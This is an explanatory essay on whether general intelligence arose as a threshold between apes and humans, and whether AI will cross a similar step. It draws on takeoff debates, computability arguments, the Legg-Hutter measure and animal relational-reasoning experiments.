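# General intelligence as a threshold: what separates humans from earlier species, and whether machines face the same step

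## The argument and the terms it depends on

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including ones that neither instinct nor design prepared the learner to handle. A spider spins webs by instinct and can learn to do little else, while people learn to build bridges, play chess and perform surgery without an instinct for any of them. Some AI researchers think that this capacity appeared in the human lineage as a step, and that machines will meet a similar step. Others think it developed gradually, or that we can infer little about computers from apes.

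Both camps start from the observation that humans live on every continent, have domesticated hundreds of plant and animal species, and have travelled beyond the atmosphere. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that writers usually credit general intelligence for this record, then questions how much such intelligence is worth to a species. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones but have produced nothing comparable, even though their ancestors and ours parted only a few million years ago and the two brains look much alike. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the human brain is three or four times larger but has the same main parts, with no extra module for engineering. It holds about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*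 (2015). The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, has the same layers in both species, with the same proportions of cell types. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) therefore suggests that humans mainly gained more modules of an existing kind.

### The argument in five steps

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew a conclusion about machines from the human case more than thirty years ago. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the rise of humankind, and expected the world afterwards to differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of other animals. A more modest version concerns a machine that is merely as good as a human:

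1. Humans are generally intelligent, and earlier species were not, or were far less so.
2. The biological change that produced humans was small.
3. The change in what they could do was vast.
4. Machine intelligence has a comparable step.
5. So a machine that thinks as well as a human will have a whole range of abilities that earlier machines lacked.

Humans already have the abilities in (5), which are new only for machines. Whether such a system would soon surpass people is a further question. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that it would, citing the narrow limits of human working memory and the ease of giving software more computing power. Accepting (5) does not require accepting these reasons.

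Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The obvious source for the first is experiments that give animals and people the same tasks, including tests of relational reasoning (reasoning about how things relate, regardless of what they look like).

Evidence from brains, genes and fossils bears on the second premise, but much depends on what counts as a small change. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the difference was probably mostly in the algorithms the brain runs. If making the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, four times larger had been enough to produce a human, he argued, our evolutionary path would have been much shorter. The two descriptions are compatible, because a small change in anatomy can accompany a large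 change in algorithms. Evidence that the anatomy changed little is therefore not enough to show that the way the brain works changed little.

Everyone agrees that the change in the third premise was vast, but its cause is disputed. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, raises the possibility that humans owe their success to far better group intelligence, through innovations such as language, and much less to superior individual minds. The relevant evidence comes from archaeology and the study of culture.

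The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which could be false even if the first three are true. MIRI supports it by noting that human brains can do astrophysics and abstract algebra, although natural selection never rewarded either. MIRI infers that whatever solved our ancestors' problems happened to make all the sciences possible at once. If a single capacity did that for brains, something like it might do the same for machines. But humans are only one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, whose author disclaims any expertise, looks for others and finds no pattern of cleverer species dominating less clever ones. Chimpanzees, for example, do not rule over leopards, which sometimes kill them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that evolution was not selecting for the abilities in question, while engineers are. Theory, the history of technology and direct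 measurements of AI systems also bear on this premise.

### Generality and human-level performance

Human generality has limits. A child learns to walk more readily than to do calculus, though calculus is objectively the easier problem. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence should be called "general"; they suspect that people use the word to flatter themselves. Their objection is fair against anyone who thinks humans can learn anything. It weakens the five-step argument less, because that argument requires only that people can learn a far wider variety of things than chimpanzees can.

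Psychologists use a similar term, the "general factor" or *g*, for a statistical summary of how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It ranks humans against each other and has no direct bearing on what separates them from apes.

Human-level AI is AI that performs about as well as people across mental tasks. Performing at this level is distinct from being general, but the two are easy to confuse because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence we have. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was highly skilled without being general. It played better than any person, but MIRI notes that it could only consider sequences of positions on a Go board. A hypothetical mind could be general without being at human level. It could be slower and more forgetful than almost any adult, and hopeless at throwing and at reading faces, yet still make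 headway in any subject given enough time. Humans evolved many specialised skills alongside their general ones, and a general learner might do without most of them. The definition allows for such a mind, though no one has yet identified one for certain.

Actual AI systems have been strong in some abilities and weak in others. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divided human cognition into ten abilities, worth ten points each, and scored two models using adapted versions of psychologists' tests for people. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from recent experience. The total is a poor measure of breadth, because quite different profiles can add up to the same number.

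This matters because premise (1) is about generality, while the conclusion is about thinking as well as a human. If breadth gave humans their new abilities, those abilities might appear in a machine well below human level. A machine that matched people on a long list of separate tests might still lack them if its makers had prepared it for each test.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, but writers disagree about how much breadth and skill that takes. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to economic value. A system could meet their standard but not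 OpenAI's, for instance if it matched an educated generalist but lacked the specialised know-how that most paid work requires.

Researchers also disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Morris and colleagues sorted AI systems into narrow and general ones in 2023, and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split and proposed five levels. In a comment for *Nature*, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, but that any exact boundary between them is arbitrary. If a definition treats every system as either general or not, AGI has to arrive as a step, however the machines themselves develop, so the definition cannot be evidence for a step.

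### Three senses of "threshold"

The claim that humans crossed a threshold can mean any of three things. A threshold in mechanism means that a new kind of cognitive machinery appeared. A threshold in ability means that the range of problems humans could solve jumped. A threshold in consequences means that their power over the world jumped.

Nuclear fission shows how consequences can jump while the mechanism stays the same. In a lump of uranium each neutron sets off, on average, some number *k* of further neutrons. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and a single starting neutron leads to a total of

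1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.8 it is 5, at 0.9 it is 10 and at 0.99 it is 100. At *k* = 1 the total has no limit. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example, and a reader's comment on a related essay gives the arithmetic. A little more uranium is enough to raise *k* past 1, though the individual collisions don't change. This is a threshold effect, meaning a large change in outcome when a smoothly changing quantity passes a critical value.

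Ability can also jump without new machinery. A person who learns to read can suddenly teach themselves many subjects with the same brain they had the year before.

Early *Homo sapiens* may show the opposite gap, having had the mental capacity for general intelligence long before the power that came from it. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, believes that general intelligence is all-or-nothing, but accepts that humans with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they started civilisation. He expects a similar, though perhaps very short, delay in AI. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who holds that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That probably goes too far. Another commenter replies that anatomically modern humans already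 depended on cooking and grinding their food by methods they had to learn from one another, which is more than any chimpanzee can do. Even so, the delay is long enough that a rocket launch is poor evidence of when, or how suddenly, the underlying ability arose.

### Discontinuity and takeoff

Identifying a jump requires an estimate of the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and sizes it by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. For example, if chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one came in 250 points above the expected figure, the discontinuity would be five years. In a real example from AI Impacts, the record on the SSDF list, which rates chess programs, jumped by a little over five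 years' worth of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in technology generally.

AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity excludes measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress but is of no interest. Much of what people cite about humans has the same form, such as visiting the Moon, which no earlier species had done. To find a discontinuity, one would need a quantity that earlier hominids already had some of, such as the variety of their tools, and a record of how quickly it had been growing. The answer can depend on which quantity is chosen. Brain size grew by small increments, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, so any discontinuity in the human story would be in some other measure.

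Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long it lasts, while "continuous" and "discontinuous" describe whether abilities grow smoothly or jump. These can vary independently, so an AI system whose abilities doubled every week on a smooth curve would have a fast, continuous takeoff. Yudkowsky's older term "hard takeoff" does not specify a length. The climb to superintelligence he sketched in 2013 might last anywhere from seconds to years.

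### The two views, and Darwin's

The threshold view is that general intelligence arrives as a step in at least one of the three senses. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view, and Ruthenis holds an especially strong form of it. The continuity view is that human and animal minds, or weaker and stronger AI systems, differ by degrees, with no special step among them. Christiano is a prominent proponent of this view for AI. AI Impacts also leans toward continuity, finding the arguments for a large jump near AGI unconvincing but considering the question open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, leans the same way. It treats threshold effects as the best argument for future jumps but expects them to matter little, because such effects also occur in other fields, where jumps are still rare.

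The classic statement of continuity is much older. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined an ape judging its own abilities dispassionately. It would say that it could plan a raid on a garden and break nuts with a stone, but admit that it could not shape the stone into a tool, much less solve a mathematical problem. Darwin called the gap immense but concluded that it "is certainly one of degree and not of kind", because other animals have the faculties people boast of, including reason, in at least an incipient form. If abstraction and self-consciousness did turn out to be peculiar to humans, he thought they might be by-products of other advanced faculties, which themselves resulted mainly from long use of a highly developed language.

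This is a claim about mechanism, and Yudkowsky and Soares are close to Darwin on that point, since they also think the same parts grew a little at a time. They disagree with the continuity view about the combined effect of those small changes.

Darwin also argued that the gap between apes and humans looks so clean because the species in between went extinct. He wrote that a scale insect, which fixes itself to a plant and never moves again, is further from an ant in mental power than an ape is from a human, but that other living insects fill the space between the ant and the scale insect. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) adds that humanlike intelligence may have evolved more than once among the hominins, with our own ancestors taking over the niche and driving the others out. If so, the width of the gap today partly reflects which species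 survived, and a comparison of humans with living chimpanzees would look much the same whether the ability had grown suddenly or gradually.

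## Theoretical reasons to think generality comes in a step, or by degrees

Since the species between apes and humans are gone, some writers look to the nature of problem-solving to work out whether general intelligence came in a step or by degrees. If it is something a mind either has or lacks, our ancestors must have acquired it at a particular point, however smoothly their brains grew. If it comes in degrees, a step is still possible, but it needs another explanation.

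### Work that many tasks share

Yudkowsky's essay *General intelligence* starts from the fact that humans are better than other primates at shipbuilding, smithing and fighting. We have no evolved instinct for using anvils, so evolution can't have prepared us for each craft separately. Yudkowsky infers that these tasks require some of the same hidden work, and that human brains do that work better.

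Shipbuilding, smithing and fighting share work that an ancient Greek would have had trouble seeing, because ships look nothing like anvils and a man trained with the spear still has to learn the sword. Someone who knows a little neuroscience can guess at some of it. All three involve grouping small movements into tactics and tactics into longer plans, which may be a job of the cerebral cortex. They also involve correcting a movement while making it, which may be a job of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. If both parts are larger in humans than in chimpanzees, or run better algorithms, humans would be better at all the crafts without having evolved for any of them in particular. Yudkowsky calls this picture hugely oversimplified. The real list of shared jobs would be much longer, and the human advantage could be a mix of new algorithms, improved old ones and a bigger brain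 to run them on.

He also thinks we underestimate how much tasks share. Learning about the cortex and cerebellum made shipbuilding and smithing look more alike, and since much about the brain remains unknown, he expects further discoveries to have the same effect. Anyone who can predict how future evidence will change their view should change it now. The rule is sound, but the forecast could be wrong, because discoveries can also show that tasks share less than they seem to. Recognising faces seems much like recognising objects, yet some people with brain damage lose the first ability and keep the second.

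How much skill two tasks share probably depends on the tasks. Driving a red car takes the same skill as driving a blue one, but noughts and crosses doesn't require a general mind. Yudkowsky notes that a program without one mastered even Go, contrary to some serious predictions. Systems that could do little else have also succeeded at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues from these cases that researchers should have become less confident since 1956 that a general mind is the best route to excellence in a particular field. The cases show that engineers can solve the tasks separately, but humans may not solve them that way, since they evolved for neither chess nor driving.

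If Yudkowsky is right about the shared work, that would explain why so many abilities improved together, but not why they improved suddenly. If the shared work got slightly better in each generation, so would every craft that relied on it. There would be a step only if the shared work itself improved suddenly, or if the crafts were impossible until it reached some minimum quality.

A rival candidate for what the crafts have in common is that people learn all of them from other people. A species whose members became better at learning from each other would improve at shipbuilding, smithing and fighting together, even if they were not much better than chimpanzees at working things out alone.

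### Differences between species and differences between people

The *g* factor, a statistical summary of how people's results on different tests correlate, may seem to support the shared-work argument. The psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' marks in French and in English. A central score based on all their results correlated at 0.88 with the French marks. Pupils apparently differ in something that affects every subject.

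But *g* describes variation among people, so a trait that everyone has equally contributes nothing to it. *General intelligence* compares this to flight in pigeons. Someone trying to build the first flying machine would learn more from studying how birds stay up than from looking for a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons fly fastest. Pigeons need wings to fly, but since they all have them, having wings doesn't explain why some pigeons are faster than others. Whatever separates humans from chimpanzees could likewise be almost constant among humans and so not show up in differences in IQ scores. The things that do vary, such as childhood health, may have nothing to do with the difference between the species.

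Yudkowsky counts *g* as weak evidence of generality, because a mind made of wholly separate skills probably wouldn't have a *g* factor. Van Schaik's *Evolution of general intelligence* reviews whether nonhuman animals also have general intelligence, and the same caution applies to them. If mice had a *g* factor, some mice would do better than others across many tasks, but this wouldn't tell us how wide a range of things a mouse can learn.

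### Universal explainers and universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that human minds differ in kind from ape minds, and that no mind could go beyond ours in the same way. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he thinks people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained, and that an AI with general intelligence would be one too.

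Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other. He concludes that a human brain can think anything an AGI can. The brain may be slower or have too little memory, but technology can make up for both.

In his view, apes lack the ability to create explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Apes copy useful behaviour without understanding what it is for. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he infers that the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that AI researchers may be only one idea away from reproducing it.

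The claim about computers is much more secure than the claim about apes. An ordinary laptop in 2012 could in principle imitate any other computer, yet Deutsch insisted that no program of the time could think. The program for creating explanations must therefore be what makes people special. The theory of computation doesn't rule out partial or clumsy versions of that program, and apes might run some of them.

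Deutsch's argument is stronger as a case against minds far above our own. If he is right, a machine could be much faster than we are but could not surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees, which is the gap Vinge expected. Someone can therefore believe in a step up to human intelligence without believing in any step beyond it. Deutsch also thinks the step took a long time to show results, because he believes our ancestors spent hundreds of thousands of years using their creativity mostly to copy their elders.

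Ruthenis builds a similar argument on Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it could carry out any calculation that any computer can. A pocket calculator that only does arithmetic is not Turing-complete, while nearly every programming language is.

This property arrives in a step. A simple controller with a fixed set of rules and one unlimited stack of cards can only read, add or remove the top card. It can check whether the brackets in a long formula match, but it can't do many other calculations, however long it works. With a second stack, it can do all of them.

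In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that human thought has crossed such a threshold. People can imagine any mathematical object, and can simplify a complicated one by grouping its parts, as when they treat a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. When they run out of memory, they can use pen and paper. Ruthenis adds that any capable agent would need this ability, because the world is too big to hold in its memory and it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

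One objection is that the bar for Turing-completeness is very low, as Ruthenis himself accepts. A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives the example of Rule 110, which is about as simple as a system can be but is still Turing-complete. It is a row of cells, each on or off. A cell is off at the next tick if it and its two neighbours are all on, if all three are off, or if only the left neighbour is on. Otherwise it is on. The commenter also points out that there is no similar threshold beyond this one.

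General-purpose computers have been universal for decades, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, but this did not make them intelligent. Many animals may be universal too, since they can update their memories and act on them, and nobody has shown that a chimpanzee's brain is not. If chimpanzees are already universal, the human advantage must come from more memory (the main difference, according to one account of human evolution), better algorithms, or a larger stock of useful ideas, all of which can improve by degrees.

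Ruthenis's answer is that general intelligence takes more than Turing-completeness. A general mind also needs a way to work out quickly how to act in a new environment, without much trial and error. For example, someone who has just read the rules of an unfamiliar board game can often see a few good moves before playing. This ability is a much better candidate for what a laptop lacks, but there is no mathematical proof that a mind either has it or doesn't. Some players see more good moves than others, and the same player sees more in an easy game than in a hard one.

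Universality also assumes unlimited memory, which no brain has. One contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that some theories will be too large for a given mind to hold, so a limit on quantity becomes a limit in kind. Deutsch replies that we can use pencils and computers. Another contributor answers that carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. A young child could learn all the symbol manipulation that Boolean logic requires and still have no idea what it was for. If understanding requires holding many things in mind at once, it depends on memory, which minds can have more or less of.

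Those who think general intelligence is all-or-nothing don't offer a practical test for it. Ruthenis thinks a weak general intelligence would be very hard to tell from an advanced system that lacked general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch denies that anyone can test for AGI as they would test software. But he accepts a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced by a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. Almost every human would fail that test, so failing it can't show that a mind lacks general intelligence.

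### Smooth causes with abrupt effects

A step in ability can come from a gradual change in whatever underlies it. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out while *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron sets off, is below 1, and keeps growing while *k* is above 1.

The effect takes time to show, as the running totals from a single starting neutron make clear:

| *k* | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
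|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 64 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 12 | 173 | 2.1 million |

After ten generations, a nuclear chain reaction just below the critical point is hard to tell apart from one just above it. After a thousand, the one below has stopped after producing about 100 neutrons, while the one above has produced millions. If human intelligence worked like this, our ancestors could have crossed the critical point long before the effects were noticeable.

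The example refutes one argument for continuity, that human abilities must have grown gradually because human brains did. But it doesn't show that intelligence has a critical point. Many gradual changes have gradual effects. For example, a slightly heavier weight stretches a spring slightly further. Uranium behaves differently because of feedback, in which neutrons release more neutrons. Physicists can also measure *k*, but nobody has identified the corresponding quantity for minds.

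Turing (1950) suggested that minds may have a critical point, as a pile of uranium does. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering the pile, and asked how many further ideas it would set off. He thought that animal minds were definitely below the critical point, but that most human minds were too, and that only a "smallish proportion" of people would respond to an idea with a whole theory. This puts the line between some humans and others, so it can't by itself explain why humans in general have done so much more than chimpanzees. It might if we counted the ideas that one person sets off in everyone else, but then the critical point would belong to a community rather than a brain. Turing said that the comparison was not meant as a convincing argument.

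In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the decisive change in humans might have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts, several factors that each had to be good enough before the combination worked, or something nobody has thought of. They say we therefore can't tell how far AI is from a similar point. They believe there is at least one threshold because of the contrast between humans and chimpanzees. The chain reaction shows that their explanation of this contrast is possible, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanation is true.

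### Measuring generality

Even Yudkowsky and Soares deny that generality is all-or-nothing, which separates them from Ruthenis. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they imagine two people new to a town. Alice memorises the turns on each route she needs, such as the one to the hardware store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps design the streets of another town.

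Beth's map gives her a bigger advantage over Alice as the town grows. With twenty places to visit, there are 190 pairs of places, and Alice needs a separate route for each pair, while Beth needs only one map. Many drivers fall between Alice and Beth. Alice might notice that two of her routes cross and combine them, or learn the layout of a single district. Each addition lets her reach more places, so her generality can grow a little at a time. Her method could still change abruptly when she first thinks of drawing a map. That would be a threshold in mechanism, but the range of journeys she could make would grow only gradually as she filled the map in.

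Game-playing programs also differ in how general they are. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, could not even play draughts. The algorithms behind AlphaGo could learn Go, chess and, in a variant, Atari video games. They were more general than Deep Blue, but they still couldn't do everyday tasks such as going to a shop to buy milk.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that there is no mature formal theory of generality. The best-known attempt at a measure comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

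Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. A game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads is an environment.
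- E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
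- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Some weighting of this kind is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would not be a correct answer on any intelligence test.

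The formula can score a specialist far below a mediocre all-rounder. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, so that their weights were 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An all-rounder that earned 0.4 in each of the two simple ones and nothing in the third would score 0.15, about 150 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations. A version of that program with a slightly longer memory ranks higher still, because it can win a game that rewards the player for doing the opposite of what it did last time, which the original program can't.

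On this measure, generality is a matter of degree, and no particular score separates general minds from the rest. But a small change in the design of a mind could still produce a large jump in its score, and we can't tell from the formula whether any such changes exist.

Researchers also can't simply calculate scores for a chimpanzee and a human, because no program can work out K for every environment. They have to approximate it, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

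An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than 10^(−30) in the formula. If humans surpass chimpanzees mainly in complicated settings such as shipyards and laboratories, the formula will give the two species almost the same score. Other weights could put their scores far apart.

### Whether any mind is fully general

Some critics object to the idea of general intelligence altogether. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called "AGI" a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also denies that general intelligence is a unified capacity.

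*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a thought experiment that LeCun uses to support his view. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random order. The brain would still receive all the information, scrambled in the same way every time, and a fully general learner could work out the scrambling. LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on the original arrangement.

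Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who notes that people are much worse at finding the longest route through a set of points than the shortest. When looking for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

Yampolskiy concludes that humans are not general intelligences, because he calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that the debate about the speed of takeoff "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But a definition can't determine how quickly machines will improve.

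A mathematical result called the No Free Lunch theorem seems to go further. According to the theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, so in this sense no mind can be good at everything. For example, suppose you have to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every possible string is equally likely. Half of the strings that begin 0000 continue with another 0, so someone who spots the pattern does no better than someone who guesses.

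Chollet points out that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, while the laws of physics make some kinds far more common than others. So a mind could do well on a very wide range of the problems that arise in the real world. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in a public dispute with LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but called human brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines" that could in theory learn anything computable. LeCun, among other examples, said humans are terrible at chess. Both may be right, since LeCun is describing how well people perform and Hassabis is describing what they could learn with enough time, memory and data.

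Yudkowsky agrees that perfect generality is impossible, and in *General intelligence* he gives a more extreme example than LeCun's. A secure hash function turns any text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Someone could choose a long random text, publish its code, and write a tiny program that stores the text. Given the code, the program could output the original text, but a superintelligence could not, unless it looked inside the program or tricked it into revealing the text.

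He calls it a continuum fallacy to infer from such cases that there is only a continuum of minds that can solve more and more problems, and therefore nothing remarkable about the gap between humans and chimpanzees and no reason to expect a sharp jump in AI. Some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Similarly, humans can learn vastly more than chimpanzees even though neither can learn everything.

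This is a reply to the claim that the limits of human intelligence rule out a jump, but not to Darwin's case for continuity, which didn't rely on those limits.

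## Experiments comparing humans with other animals

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reviewed decades of experiments comparing humans with other animals and concluded that Darwin was wrong to call the mental difference one of degree. They argue that other animals are good at relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike or one object being to the left of another, but that only humans reason systematically about relations between relations, even when the things involved look nothing alike.

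Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Nests don't look like doghouses, so the children must be comparing their roles. The meaning of "John loves Mary" also depends on roles, since swapping the names changes it. Penn and colleagues think that language, explaining events by hidden causes and understanding other minds all require the ability to handle roles. If they are right, humans have crossed a threshold in how the mind works, although Penn and colleagues accept that this ability must have evolved in the ordinary way.

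### Matching one pair to another

The usual test of relational reasoning in animals is the relational match-to-sample task. The animal sees a sample pair and has to choose between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB and the wrong one is CD. If the sample is EF, the right choice is GH and the wrong one is JJ. The right pair never shares an item with the sample, so an animal can't succeed by matching items. By 2008 chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla had passed with pairs, while baboons and pigeons had passed with larger groups of icons.

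Penn and colleagues think an animal could pass the test without any concept of sameness. It could estimate how varied the icons in each display are, then choose the display whose variety is closest to the sample's. One measure of variety is entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is 0 when all the icons in a display are alike. When they are all different, it is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach the number of icons, which is 4 for sixteen icons and 1 for two. An animal that relies on variety should therefore struggle when a display of different icons shrinks from sixteen to two, because it now has to tell 1 from 0 instead of 4 from 0. Shrinking a display of identical icons should cause no extra trouble, since its entropy stays at 0.

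Fagot and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2001. They taught the task to two adult baboons and two adult humans, using arrays of sixteen icons, and all four could then do it with new icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the humans did about as well as before, while the baboons did as well as before on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" trials.

This is good evidence that those two baboons were judging variety. It is weaker evidence about the two species, partly because the sample was tiny. The people had also used words for "same" and "different" all their lives and the baboons hadn't, so the experiment can't separate what each species inherits from what its members have learned. Variety affects people's answers too, though most people sharply distinguish a display with no variety from one with any.

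Baboons also seem to learn sameness again for each new kind of problem. In another experiment that Penn and colleagues describe, baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and separately learned to sort objects into food and non-food. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they reliably treated two foods, or two non-foods, as "the same".

The best evidence of analogy in an animal came from one chimpanzee, Sarah, whose trainers had taught her to use symbols. In 1981 researchers reported that she could complete analogies between geometric shapes and judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Later tests with shapes, published in 2001, showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because each involved two features. Nobody has repeated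 the padlock test with Sarah or any other animal.

Chimpanzees have also had trouble with scale models. Seven of them watched an experimenter hide a miniature drink can in a small model of a room or enclosure, then looked for a real can in the full-sized one. Six did better than chance when each hiding place looked like its miniature. When all the hiding places looked identical, so that only their positions could help, two succeeded. The positions never changed, so those two may have memorised which spot in the model went with which spot in the full-sized space. Children can use simple models by age three, but those under five sometimes fail the version that depends entirely on position.

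### Parrots, dolphins and the use of words

Several researchers who worked with animals replied to Penn and colleagues in the same issue of the journal. Irene Pepperberg described Alex, a grey parrot who could answer spoken questions. Shown two unfamiliar objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?", he named the colour, shape or material, or said "none". A single estimate of how varied the objects were would not be enough to answer these questions, because Alex had to say which feature matched or differed. Later, without further training, he also answered "none" when asked which of two equally large objects was bigger.

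Penn and colleagues replied that they had never thought only people could recognise perceptual similarity. They deny that other animals understand roles, and sameness involves no distinct roles, since "A is the same as B" means the same as "B is the same as A". The distinction is fair, but it makes the matching task much less useful to both sides, because if the task doesn't test roles, neither passing nor failing it is evidence about whether an animal understands them.

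Herman, Uyeyama and Pack offered an example that does involve roles. They had taught a dolphin called Akeakamai a language of gestures, in which two signs for objects followed by a third sign told her to take the second object to the first, so she had to use the order of the signs to work out which object to move. When her trainers added signs for places, she carried out sequences of four or five gestures correctly the first time she saw them. She could also press a "no" paddle to report that an object was missing. When they asked her to take something to an object that wasn't there, she took it to that paddle instead.

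Penn and colleagues accept that animals' mental representations have structure, and cite the dolphin research as part of the evidence. But they think animals can recombine only what they can perceive. Akeakamai's instructions all concerned visible objects and places, so her success doesn't refute this claim. It does show that an animal can follow a rule about who does what to which object and apply it to new cases.

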